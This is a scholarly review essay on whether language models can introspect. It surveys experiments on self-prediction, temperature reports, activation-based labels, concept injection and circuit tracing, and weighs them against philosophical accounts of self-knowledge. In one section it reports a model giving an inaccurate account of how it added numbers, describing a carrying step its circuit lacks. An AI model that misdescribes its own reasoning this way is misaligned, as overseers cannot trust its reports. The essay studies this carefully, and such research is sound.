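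This result conflicts with *Looking Inward* less than it seems, because neither paper found much self-knowledge in models without special training. The papers differ on whether trained models have an advantage because they have access to their own states or because they resemble the model being predicted. Settling that would require giving the same training to nearly identical models. The grammar prompts were also questions about English, not really about the model. A model can judge which of two sentences is better English by considering the sentences, much as Evans answers whether he expects a war by considering the world. So a model with access to its own probabilities might still not use them to answer.

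### The thermometer

A more direct dispute about what an outsider can infer concerns models' reports of their temperature setting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* defines introspection causally, which rules out some fluent self-reports. One of Google's Gemini models wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it had written it, claiming among other things to have read the poem aloud several times. Comsa and Shanahan reject this as imitation of human writers. In their temperature example, the model judged its setting from a sentence it had written about elephants. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW" because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high setting, it wrote a line about love hidden in "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comsa and Shanahan count this as minimal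 introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and he correctly says he has a fever. His report meets the definition, but he hasn't introspected, since anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

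Song and colleagues also repeated the elephant test on four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a sentence, a "factual" sentence or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, they compared a model's judgment of its own temperature with judgments that models made from the prompt and the sentence. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another. But their accuracy was also no better than chance, so we can learn little from the comparison about whether a model knows more about its own temperature than an outsider could infer.

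Temperature is also unusually hard for a network to report. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from the resulting words. Failing to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about a network's ability to report its internal states. The proposed definition also has the odd consequence that a model introspecting on a certain state stops doing so if someone invents a way to read that state from outside with less computation, even though nothing in the model has changed.

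### Labels from the model's own activations

Other researchers have tested reports about states that are inside the network. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a technique called neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For the language model version, they chose a direction w in the space of activations, ran the model on a sentence, and averaged its activations over the sentence into a single vector h. The sentence's label was then

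1 if w · h is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The model saw a list of labeled sentences and was asked to label a new one without being told what the labels meant.

The sentences described moral and immoral acts in the first person. One direction was chosen because it best separated the moral acts from the immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels more accurately when given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on components with more variation than on those with less. Its accuracy stayed well below what someone who could see all the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of what goes on inside them.

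But a label that comes from the activations may also be obvious from the sentence. A stranger who had seen a few labelled examples could guess the label of "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", which is one of the sentences. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral and immoral labels before computing the direction. The resulting direction is still in the model's activations, but it no longer corresponds to anything a reader would notice. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, they trained a simple classifier on the word vectors the network starts from, before any layer has processed them, and this classifier was at least as accurate as the model.

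The shuffling shows that the model's success depended on the meaning of the sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model has no access to the shuffled direction, because the model might have access but be unable to work out from the examples which direction the experimenter means.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a state closer to a thought. They gave models prompts such as one claiming, on the authority of the BBC, that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasoned about its answer, they took its activations from each layer and step, inserted them into a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of layers and steps for which the text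 mentioned Paris:

BD(Paris) = (1 / nL) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(i, ℓ),

where n is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψ(i, ℓ) is 1 if the text for that step and layer mentions Paris and 0 if it doesn't. The experimenters sorted the scores into three levels and had the model predict the level for new cases after seeing examples. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report that the models often did well above chance.

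Singh and colleagues gave the same task to classifiers that saw only the starting vectors for the subject of the question and the false answer, such as France and New York. Without the rest of the prompt, the classifiers had no sign that these names came from a conflict between two answers.

| Model and answer | Accuracy of the model's own prediction | Accuracy of a classifier that saw two names |
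|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more easily. The comparison may have favoured the classifiers somewhat, because they could use 450 examples and the models saw only 30. Even so, a model could have made these predictions without using the states being predicted.

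Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector for the false answer to the activations, and the model's predictions of the dominance scores shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model computes its prediction from the two names, disturbing its representation of one name would also shift the prediction. The experiment shows that the prediction depends on an internal representation, but not that the model represents how dominant that representation is.

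### Removing the outsider's clues

Ji-An and colleagues had also claimed that models can control their activations, because when they asked a model to imitate the examples labeled 1, its activations were further along the chosen direction. But a model can do this by writing a sentence about a kind act. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) ruled this out by having the model write the same sentence 50 times. After each turn, they gave it a score from 0 to 100 and asked it to raise the score. They computed the score from its activations but didn't tell it how. In some runs, activations associated with, say, positive sentiment raised the score, in others they lowered it, and in the rest the score was random.

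If a model could control the state, the first two kinds of run should have moved its activations in opposite directions. But in the sentiment runs at the middle layer, the activations drifted towards the positive in all three kinds. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The experiment tests control, which is harder than reporting, since a person can know that she is anxious without being able to stop.

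In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network has any private information to report. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations offered little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 per cent of questions, so predicting one model's success was nearly as good as predicting the other's. On questions that only one model got right, the model's own activations were better by about five per cent for factual questions but had no advantage in mathematics.

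Resemblance between models can therefore make a model seem to have access to itself when it is only similar to itself, or hide private information when the outsider is similar enough to have an equivalent. The factual result comes from a classifier reading the models' activations, not from self-reports, so it shows only that the models had private information that a report could draw on.

### Why privileged access is not containment

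Suppose Oscar says aloud "Water is a liquid, you know", and judges at the same time "I am thinking that water is a liquid". Everyone in the room can tell what he is thinking. His judgment still contains the thought, because containment depends on what the judgment is made of, not on what other people know. The same applies to the model that reads about Anna's keys. Anyone who has read the story can predict that the model represents the keys as in the drawer. If the outsider is always right, the model can't be more accurate, even if its report carries forward the same state it formed while reading.

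A person or model can also judge its own state better than outsiders can, even when the judgment doesn't contain that state. A patient may be the only person who has seen his blood test results, but his judgment that his cholesterol is high doesn't contain the cholesterol, and the laboratory may have made a mistake. Similarly, a network could form a separate description of its own states that no outsider can read. Its reports would then be more accurate than any outsider's predictions, but they could still misdescribe the states.

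The table below compares the model's reports with what an outsider could infer, for each of the four ways a clause can get into a report. It assumes that the outsider is capable and has seen the same training examples as the model, and that the state was in place before the model began to answer.

| How the clause gets into the report | State obvious from the prompt | State hidden from the outsider |
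|---|---|---|
| Production | No advantage | No advantage |
| Carry-over | No advantage | Advantage |
| Separate description | No advantage | Advantage |
| Causal bypassing | No advantage | No advantage |

Carry-over and separate description have the same entries in both columns, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them. If the experimenter measured the state after the report, the entries for production would change. The report would match the state perfectly, and an outsider who had seen only the prompt might have been unable to predict which clause the model would write. But an outsider who had also read the report would know as much as the model.

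The positive result in *Looking Inward* could come from any internal process. Singh and colleagues note that self-simulation would give a model privileged access without any representation of its own states. Self-simulation wouldn't give containment either. If a model represents "Fuji" and works out that the second character is "u", its report "the second character would be u" depends on the representation of Fuji but doesn't include Fuji in its content. A report answering the simpler question of what the model would write would include it. Binder and colleagues left that question out because a model could answer it by ignoring everything before the inner prompt and continuing the text. They were right to exclude it from a test of privileged access, but it is the closest their set-up comes to Burge's case, in which a thinker ascribes a thought by thinking it.

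The negative results on temperature concern a setting that has no content, so no report could contain it in Burge's sense. In the neurofeedback task, however, the label may come from the state that defines it, even though an outsider could have guessed the label from the sentence. When a model labels the sentence about hating the baby, it probably does so by representing the act as wrong, and the experimenters chose the moral direction because it tracks whether an act is wrong. Singh and colleagues compare the task to classifying the sentiment of a text, which also uses a network's internal states and which nobody calls introspection. This comparison is a good reason to deny that the task shows privileged access, but it leaves open whether the model reuses the state. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the state while keeping the sentence the same. Even then, a bare "1" doesn't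 ascribe a thought to anyone, so the model would also have to say what it was representing.

Researchers can meet both requirements by planting a concept in the model's activations and asking the model to name it. Someone who reads only the prompt can't see the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Lindsey's experiments of this kind with demonstrating privileged access. A model could still succeed in these experiments by describing the planted concept without using it as part of the report.

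## Planting a concept and asking the model to name it

Most experiments of this kind follow a procedure that Lindsey developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It works as follows for the concept of volcanoes.

1. He gives the model the request "Tell me about volcanoes" and records its activations at one layer, at the last position before its reply.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average activations from those for "volcanoes". Whatever the requests have in common largely cancels out, and the remainder is the vector for *volcanoes*.
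3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. He asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, he adds the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at the same layer.
5. Another model grades the answer. To succeed, the answer has to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the right concept, and the claim has to come before the name.

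The order matters because a model could otherwise infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey therefore counts one answer as a failure even though it correctly named the concept. The model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

### What the Claude models reported

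Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025 and the most capable of the nine, did best. They succeeded on about 20% of trials when the word was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up the network. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other kinds of words. Models that had only learned to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, succeeded no more often than they raised false alarms.

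Even the best models failed on most trials. If the injection was weak, they usually reported nothing. If it was very strong, the concept dominated the answer. With *vegetables* planted, for example, a model wrote only that fruits and vegetables were good for it. With *oceans* planted, a model denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The planted state affected its words, but the model didn't ascribe the state to itself.

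An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injections didn't produce more yeses. Another possibility is that the injection makes the model more likely to talk about volcanoes, and answering yes lets it do so. Lindsey therefore changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials. It did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, but only two answers in 50 suggested any awareness of the planted concept.

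In another experiment, Lindsey added a concept vector over the words of an unrelated sentence. In one run he asked the model what word it was thinking about, and in another he asked it to copy out the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so the injection hadn't simply made them misread the sentence as containing the concept's word.

### Disowning a word

In a further experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the reply himself. Claude's software lets users do this, and the model treats the inserted text as its own earlier output. When he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident, Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

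Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the vector for *bread* added over the sentence, before the inserted word. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect. Adding the *bread* vector after the inserted word, during the follow-up question, didn't have the same effect either. The effect was strongest just over halfway up the network, and adding the vector at the layer that had worked best for naming concepts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms are involved.

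This is the best evidence in Lindsey's paper for carry-over, in which activations from an earlier position help to produce the report. The vector can't have worked merely by making the word "bread" more likely, since "bread" was already in the text and the question was whether the model had meant to say it. But the model may only have had to compare the word with the stored activations. The report "I meant to say bread" could then depend on a match with the earlier state while taking its content from the text. The report is also about the past, so Burge's guarantee would not apply to it. In this case it is false in the ordinary sense, since Lindsey chose the word.

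### Apples

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. The largest such study is *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald. They planted 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at a range of layers and strengths, running over 61,000 trials on Qwen and 26,000 on Llama. They scored separately whether the model claimed to detect something and whether it named the right concept. The rates below leave out incoherent answers.

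| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of detection | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen gave 4,733 wrong names, and 3,542 of them were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6%. This may be partly because "apple" is Qwen's default word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. But "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, even though Llama hardly ever says "apple" when asked to name a word. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong names tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts it was supposed to name.

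Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that if the mechanism were sensitive to content, wrong names would be related to the planted concept. Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grading model to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so "hamburger" would count as a correct name for *food*. The grading model therefore counted near misses as correct, and the names it counted as wrong were bound to be unrelated. However, the grading can't explain why three-quarters of the wrong names were the same word, and if anything it makes the rates of correct naming too high.

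Some of the models' yes answers are also doubtful. Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript in which a researcher questions another AI model, and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into that other model, though the transcript gave no evidence either way. At many layers, injecting a concept into the models being tested made them say yes about the other model as often as about themselves. Between layers 20 and 35, Qwen said yes about itself much more often than about the other model. But at layer 30 and the highest injection strength, on 29% of trials it also claimed to feel that it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

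An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between the two kinds of yes as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that long prompts about the model itself also produced few yes answers at those layers. Much of the gap seems to be due to the length of the transcript rather than whom it was about.

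### What a wrong name shows

Suppose the planted concept is *volcanoes* and Qwen reports a thought about an apple. The planted state presumably caused the claim that there was a thought, because Qwen never made that claim without an injection, but the name came from somewhere else. Similarly, someone who hears a noise downstairs and says "That's the cat" may be right that something is there, but she would have said the same if it had been a burglar.

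So the report picks out the planted state by a description, roughly "whatever is unusual in me at the moment", and the concept it names is a guess at what fits that description. Burge's argument doesn't apply to such a report, because a model can report that something is there without representing volcanoes in the report. The report can be true, and caused by the planted state, without containing that state.

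A wrong name rules out containment only for the report in which it occurs. The model might still produce correct names in a different way, and Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments relevant to this possibility.

In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening reply, "Ok.", with the planted concept's word, such as "Bread." Without an injection, this clue never led a model to claim one. With an injection, the clue improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35, while the largest rise in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%, at layer 75. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect an anomaly internally and identify the concept by other means. But we would expect a visible clue to help with naming in any case. A photograph also helps a witness who really saw a man's face to name him, and has less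 effect on whether the witness reports seeing anyone.

In the second, more telling experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so the vector was absent while Qwen wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections at layer 50 or above, Qwen mentioned the planted concept much less often. At those layers, naming the concept apparently depended on the vector still being present during the answer. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. The result is therefore weakest in the range that matters most, which includes the layers where Qwen's claims about itself are most credible. Qwen may, though, have named too few concepts at these layers for a drop to show.

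The third experiment measured how far into its answer Qwen named a concept. For injections at layers 20 to 35, wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Qwen often answered yes or no with its first word. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it gives its default word unless the injection has had time to override it. However, someone with a name on the tip of her tongue is also slow and sometimes right, so the delay alone doesn't show that the correct names came only from the injection.

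### Recovering the content after the injection has ended

Other researchers have found more information about content. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model for writing code. The researchers added a vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking anything. The text of the exchange was the same with or without the injection, so only the stored keys and values carried any trace of it.

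When they asked only whether the model detected an injected thought, injecting one raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first included a text explaining how stored activations could inform a later answer, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on average. But in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same text lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, mostly because the model then said yes whether or not there had been an injection.

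To find out where in the network a "yes" appears, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens. Normally, the model turns only the top layer's vector into scores for the next word. The logit lens applies the same final step to a vector from a lower layer,

scores(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ, t)),

where W is the final matrix and norm is the rescaling that the network normally does just before it. The result is the word the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. After an injection, "yes" became likely only from about layer 48 and reached nearly 100% around layer 60, before dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar. On trials where their models answered no, the ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection.

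A middle-layer "yes" is the experimenter's reading of the network, not a report by the model, which then answered no in these cases. But it does mean that more information about the injection can reach the upper layers than the models' answers show.

To test naming, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, plus the option that they had injected nothing, and asked for the number of the planted one. They shuffled the list between trials and read the answer with the logit lens at layer 62. They then calculated the mutual information between the planted concept C and the model's choice G,

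I(C; G) = H(G) − H(G | C),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. This is zero if the choice doesn't depend on the planted concept at all, and log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, if each concept always leads to its own number. With the explanatory text, the result was 1.05 bits, which is roughly what it takes to narrow nine candidates down to four or five. The best of the 24 combinations of wording and background text gave 1.66 bits.

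The model identified some concepts much more accurately than others. With the explanatory text, it chose *programming* 99.7% of the time when that was the planted concept, but it also chose it on 43% of trials overall. It often chose *truth* too, and almost never chose *cats* or *bread*, even when they were planted. *Love* is better evidence that the model is sensitive to the planted concept, because the model chose it 39% of the time when it was planted and only 5% of the time overall. So this model has default answers, much as Qwen3-235B has "apple", but the planted concept still affects its choice.

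Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't separate two ways a concept can become more likely. The model might recognise the planted concept as something in its own state, or the injection might just have left that concept more active. The numbered list deals with the simplest version of this objection. The vector is gone by the time the model answers, and if *love* is number 3 on one trial and number 7 on the next, a general tendency to say "love" won't produce the right number.

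The trace of *love* in the stored activations could still make the entry "love", and with it the entry's number, stand out when the model reads the list. A shopper may likewise pick a song title from a list because it seems familiar, without realising that the song was playing in the last shop she visited. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They claim that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to produce the answer, but not that the model represents it as one of its own states. The prompt that yielded the most information about content was one under which the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance.

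That is still a substantial result for the question of reuse, because carry-over requires a representation that persists and supplies the content of a later answer. The result lacks self-ascription, which the yes-or-no question doesn't clearly supply either. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the combinations of wording and background text that improved detection also tended to improve naming, with a correlation of 0.68 across 24 combinations. We would expect this if detection and naming used the same information, but neither of two larger models showed a significant correlation.

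### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues questioned whether a model that answers "yes" means "someone altered my activations" or only "something is odd." In Lindsey's experiment, both are true on exactly the same trials, because an injected concept is the only thing that makes a trial unusual. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and began the prompt with several sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with, say, sushi, and had to bring it into every conversation.

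In the first test, models could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there wasn't. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials, but it reported one on 10.9% of trials with an injection and 48.5% of trials with prompts like the sushi one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B came closer to Claude's results, and they also mistook some of these prompts for injections.

This might be excusable, since "injection" was the less misleading of the two available answers. Singh and colleagues therefore also told the models about the prompts and offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B identified real injections correctly on 40.2% of trials and called them prompt manipulations on 37.6%. It called the prompts injections on only 17.3% of trials, so its answers weren't random, but on more than half of the prompt trials it said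 that nothing had happened. The combinations of model and wording that did well enough on the two-answer test to match Lindsey's pattern didn't reliably distinguish the two interventions. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the models' "yes" answers.

The layer at which they injected the concept may have made the task harder. They searched for the layer that gave the most correct answers, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2, near the bottom of the network. An injection there changes the word vectors before the network has done much processing, so its later effects could well resemble those of different words in the prompt. Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way up. Other researchers have trained a Qwen model specifically to detect injections, and according to Singh and colleagues it reached 95.5% with no false alarms. They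 leave such models aside because the training may have installed a mechanism for that one task.

Their test matters less for containment than for the claim that models can detect when someone has tampered with them. Oscar can be right that he is thinking about sushi without knowing whether an advertisement or his own hunger put the thought there. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out, the sushi prompt also changes the network's internal states. A model that mistakes the prompt for an injection may therefore be right about the content of its state and wrong only about its source. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system that really monitored its states might have no information about their source.

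### Whether a correct name reuses the planted state

When a model does name *volcanoes*, the simplest explanation is that the vector pushed out its own word. For a small injection, the score of word i changes by roughly

Δz(i) ≈ α · (wᵢ · Jv),

where α is the strength, v is the vector, J stands for what the remaining layers do to a small change, and wᵢ is the row of the final matrix that scores word i. If Jv lines up with the row for "volcano", a stronger injection makes that word likelier whatever the question. This is how Lederman and Mahowald explain the correct names. Lindsey also finds the naming unsurprising, since models under the influence of a concept vector usually talk about that concept. What he thinks needs explaining is how they notice it.

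The way Lindsey makes his vectors supports this explanation. He records them just before a model starts writing about volcanoes, so they may encode a readiness to produce the word as much as the concept.

Even so, a name that the vector produces reuses the planted state in one respect, because the state supplies the content directly and the model doesn't describe it separately. If the vector had been for *oceans*, the model would have said "oceans". But a strong enough injection would lead to the same word even if someone had asked the model what it did on holiday. Similarly, a man who is thinking about his former wife and calls his new wife by her name reveals his thought without ascribing it to himself.

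If Lederman and Mahowald are right about Qwen, two processes produce the report "I detect a thought about volcanoes." One supplies the claim that there is a thought, without any information about volcanoes, and the other supplies the word "volcanoes" without attributing a thought to the model. Their outputs are combined only in the sentence, so this isn't containment. Lindsey's results don't show whether Claude is different, because he counted an answer as a success only when it both claimed detection and named the concept.

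An experimenter could make the push less useful by planting *volcanoes* during the first sentence of a text and *bread* during the second. After stopping the injections, she would ask which one the model had been thinking about during the first sentence. Any lingering push would favour both words, so the model could answer reliably only by drawing on the activations at the right positions. Success would be good evidence of carry-over, but not of self-ascription.

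### Whether a planted vector can stand in for a thought

Nothing in the conversation leads up to a planted concept, and the experimenter adds it again at every position, which doesn't happen when a model reads or writes normally. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter this situation in training. He also warns that a vector may represent more than the concept the experimenter intends. If a vector for *volcanoes* also represents something like danger, an answer about danger would be marked wrong even though it correctly described part of the planted state.

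The problem is worse for vectors that were not made from a word. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which had to be larger before Opus 4.1 reported detecting a thought. At that larger size, it did so on 9 of 100 trials. For these and for reversed concept vectors, the words it gave, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", formed no pattern. We can't call them wrong names, since a random vector may not represent anything. A vector made from the model's own response to "volcanoes" arguably represents the content that training gave that word.

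There is some evidence that concept vectors resemble states that the network forms on its own. When Lindsey asked models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, their activations moved towards the vector for *aquariums*. They moved less when he told the models not to think about aquariums, even though that instruction also contains the word. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance had disappeared by the last layer, so the concept was present without affecting what the model wrote. It would be fairer to ask a model to report a state like this than an injected one, because the model formed it in response to an ordinary request. But anyone who read the request would know the concept, so a correct report would not have to draw on the state.

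Even a perfect concept vector would supply only a concept, not a complete thought. Lindsey lists planting whole propositions as future work. This could reveal errors that planting a single concept can't. For example, a model might report the right subject with the wrong predicate, or report believing a proposition that it was only representing.

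## Tracing the circuits that produce a self-report

The computation between the injection and the answer determines whether a model's "yes" and the concept it names come from the same state. Researchers have begun to trace such computations, looking for circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together.

### Carrying the one

The clearest case of a self-report that doesn't match what it describes involves a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. (Lindsey also devised the injection experiment.) They trained a substitute for the model's feedforward parts, using 30 million "features", components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of Texas or a number ending in 9. This let them trace an answer back through the features that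 contributed to it.

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answered 95. It used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

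When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the circuit has no carrying step. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the 9 in 95 came from the rough estimate and not from 3 + 5 + 1.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because the method describes a substitute network, they check its results by altering features in Claude itself. The feature for 6 and 9 passed such a check. Surprisingly, it was also active when the model was about to write the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When they swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

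The researchers attribute the false explanation to the model having learned the two skills differently. Training favored whatever weights gave good answers to sums, whereas the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add. This is plausible, but it's an inference, because the researchers traced the circuit back from "95" and not from the words of the explanation. If they are right, the explanation is a case of causal bypassing, since its words come from a habit acquired in training. But the model might instead have a further state that misrepresents its own method of adding, which would make the explanation a separate description in the narrower sense. Someone would have to trace "carried the 1" back in the same way to find out.

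Either way, we can learn little about containment from the example, because the model was explaining how it reached an answer. Burge's guarantee covers what a person is thinking, not how she came to think it, so it doesn't rule out mistakes like those of the shoppers who misexplained their choice of stockings. A report that the answer was 95 could still have reused the model's representation of 95.

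### Releasing a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used similar tools to find out how a model detects an injected concept. They worked mainly on Gemma 3 27B and injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 38% of these trials and on none of the trials without an injection.

The false alarm rate depends on a small detail of the prompt, the trial number at the start of each question. These numbers were between 1 and 10. Some numbers outside that range made the model report thoughts that weren't there, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report one about apples.

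Two groups of features account for most of the detection. The first, which Macar and colleagues call gates, consists of about 200 features in layers 45 to 61. They are active when there is no injection and push the model towards answering "No". The most influential gate, in layer 45, is also active in ordinary text just before an emphatic refusal, such as "a resounding NO". Injecting a vector makes the gates less active, and so does injecting its negative.

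The second group, the evidence carriers, numbers in the hundreds of thousands. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates.

To test this account, the researchers left the injection in place but reset chosen features to the values they have without an injection. Resetting the gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates the values they have under injection, on trials without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the carriers cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but the researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to get that drop. Resetting the carriers also made the most influential gate about twice as active.

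Resetting the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" made no noticeable difference. Gemma therefore seems to answer "Yes" mostly because something stops pushing it towards "No".

### How far detecting and naming overlap

To measure naming separately from detection, Macar and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, up to "The thought is about", and let the model finish the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates had removed about three-quarters of the detections, but it reduced correct naming only to 46.2%. So the model could often name a concept it would otherwise have denied detecting.

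The injection layer also affects detection and naming differently. Detection was best when the vector was injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the top. That fits the simple explanation that the vector makes the model more likely to output the word it represents, but the researchers did not trace the naming circuit. They inferred from these comparisons that naming relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

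The overlap is greater among the carriers. Resetting them reduced naming from 57.7% to 38.3%, a bigger drop than from resetting the gates. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to *granite* and one for astronomy that responds to *constellations*. These could supply content for the name as well as evidence to the gates. But resetting 441,000 features removes much of what the injection changed, which would probably harm any later process that used the injection.

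Of the four routes from a state to a report, detection most resembles separate description, though the description is very thin. The gates are further states that respond to the injected one, and the answer comes from them, but all they convey is whether something is there. The injected content triggers the answer without entering it. In one circuit for *bread*, features for food led through features for the boundary between a question and its answer to features that precede a "yes". (The researchers had also given the model extra training to report injections in this case.)

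A test with opposite vectors supports this reading. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, both directions made the model claim to detect a thought, even though two opposite vectors can hardly have the same content.

Naming looks more like carry-over, because the content of the name depends on which vector the experimenter injected. But in the test of naming, the experimenters supplied the words "I detect an injected thought". The self-ascription and the content may both depend on the carriers without either being part of the other.

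### What post-training changes

A version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported detecting a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. After post-training, the later stage that turns such a model into an assistant, Gemma reported a thought about as often on trials with an injection but no longer did so on trials without one. The most influential gate also responds much more weakly to injections in the version without post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have given the model a reliable default answer of "no", which an injection can override.

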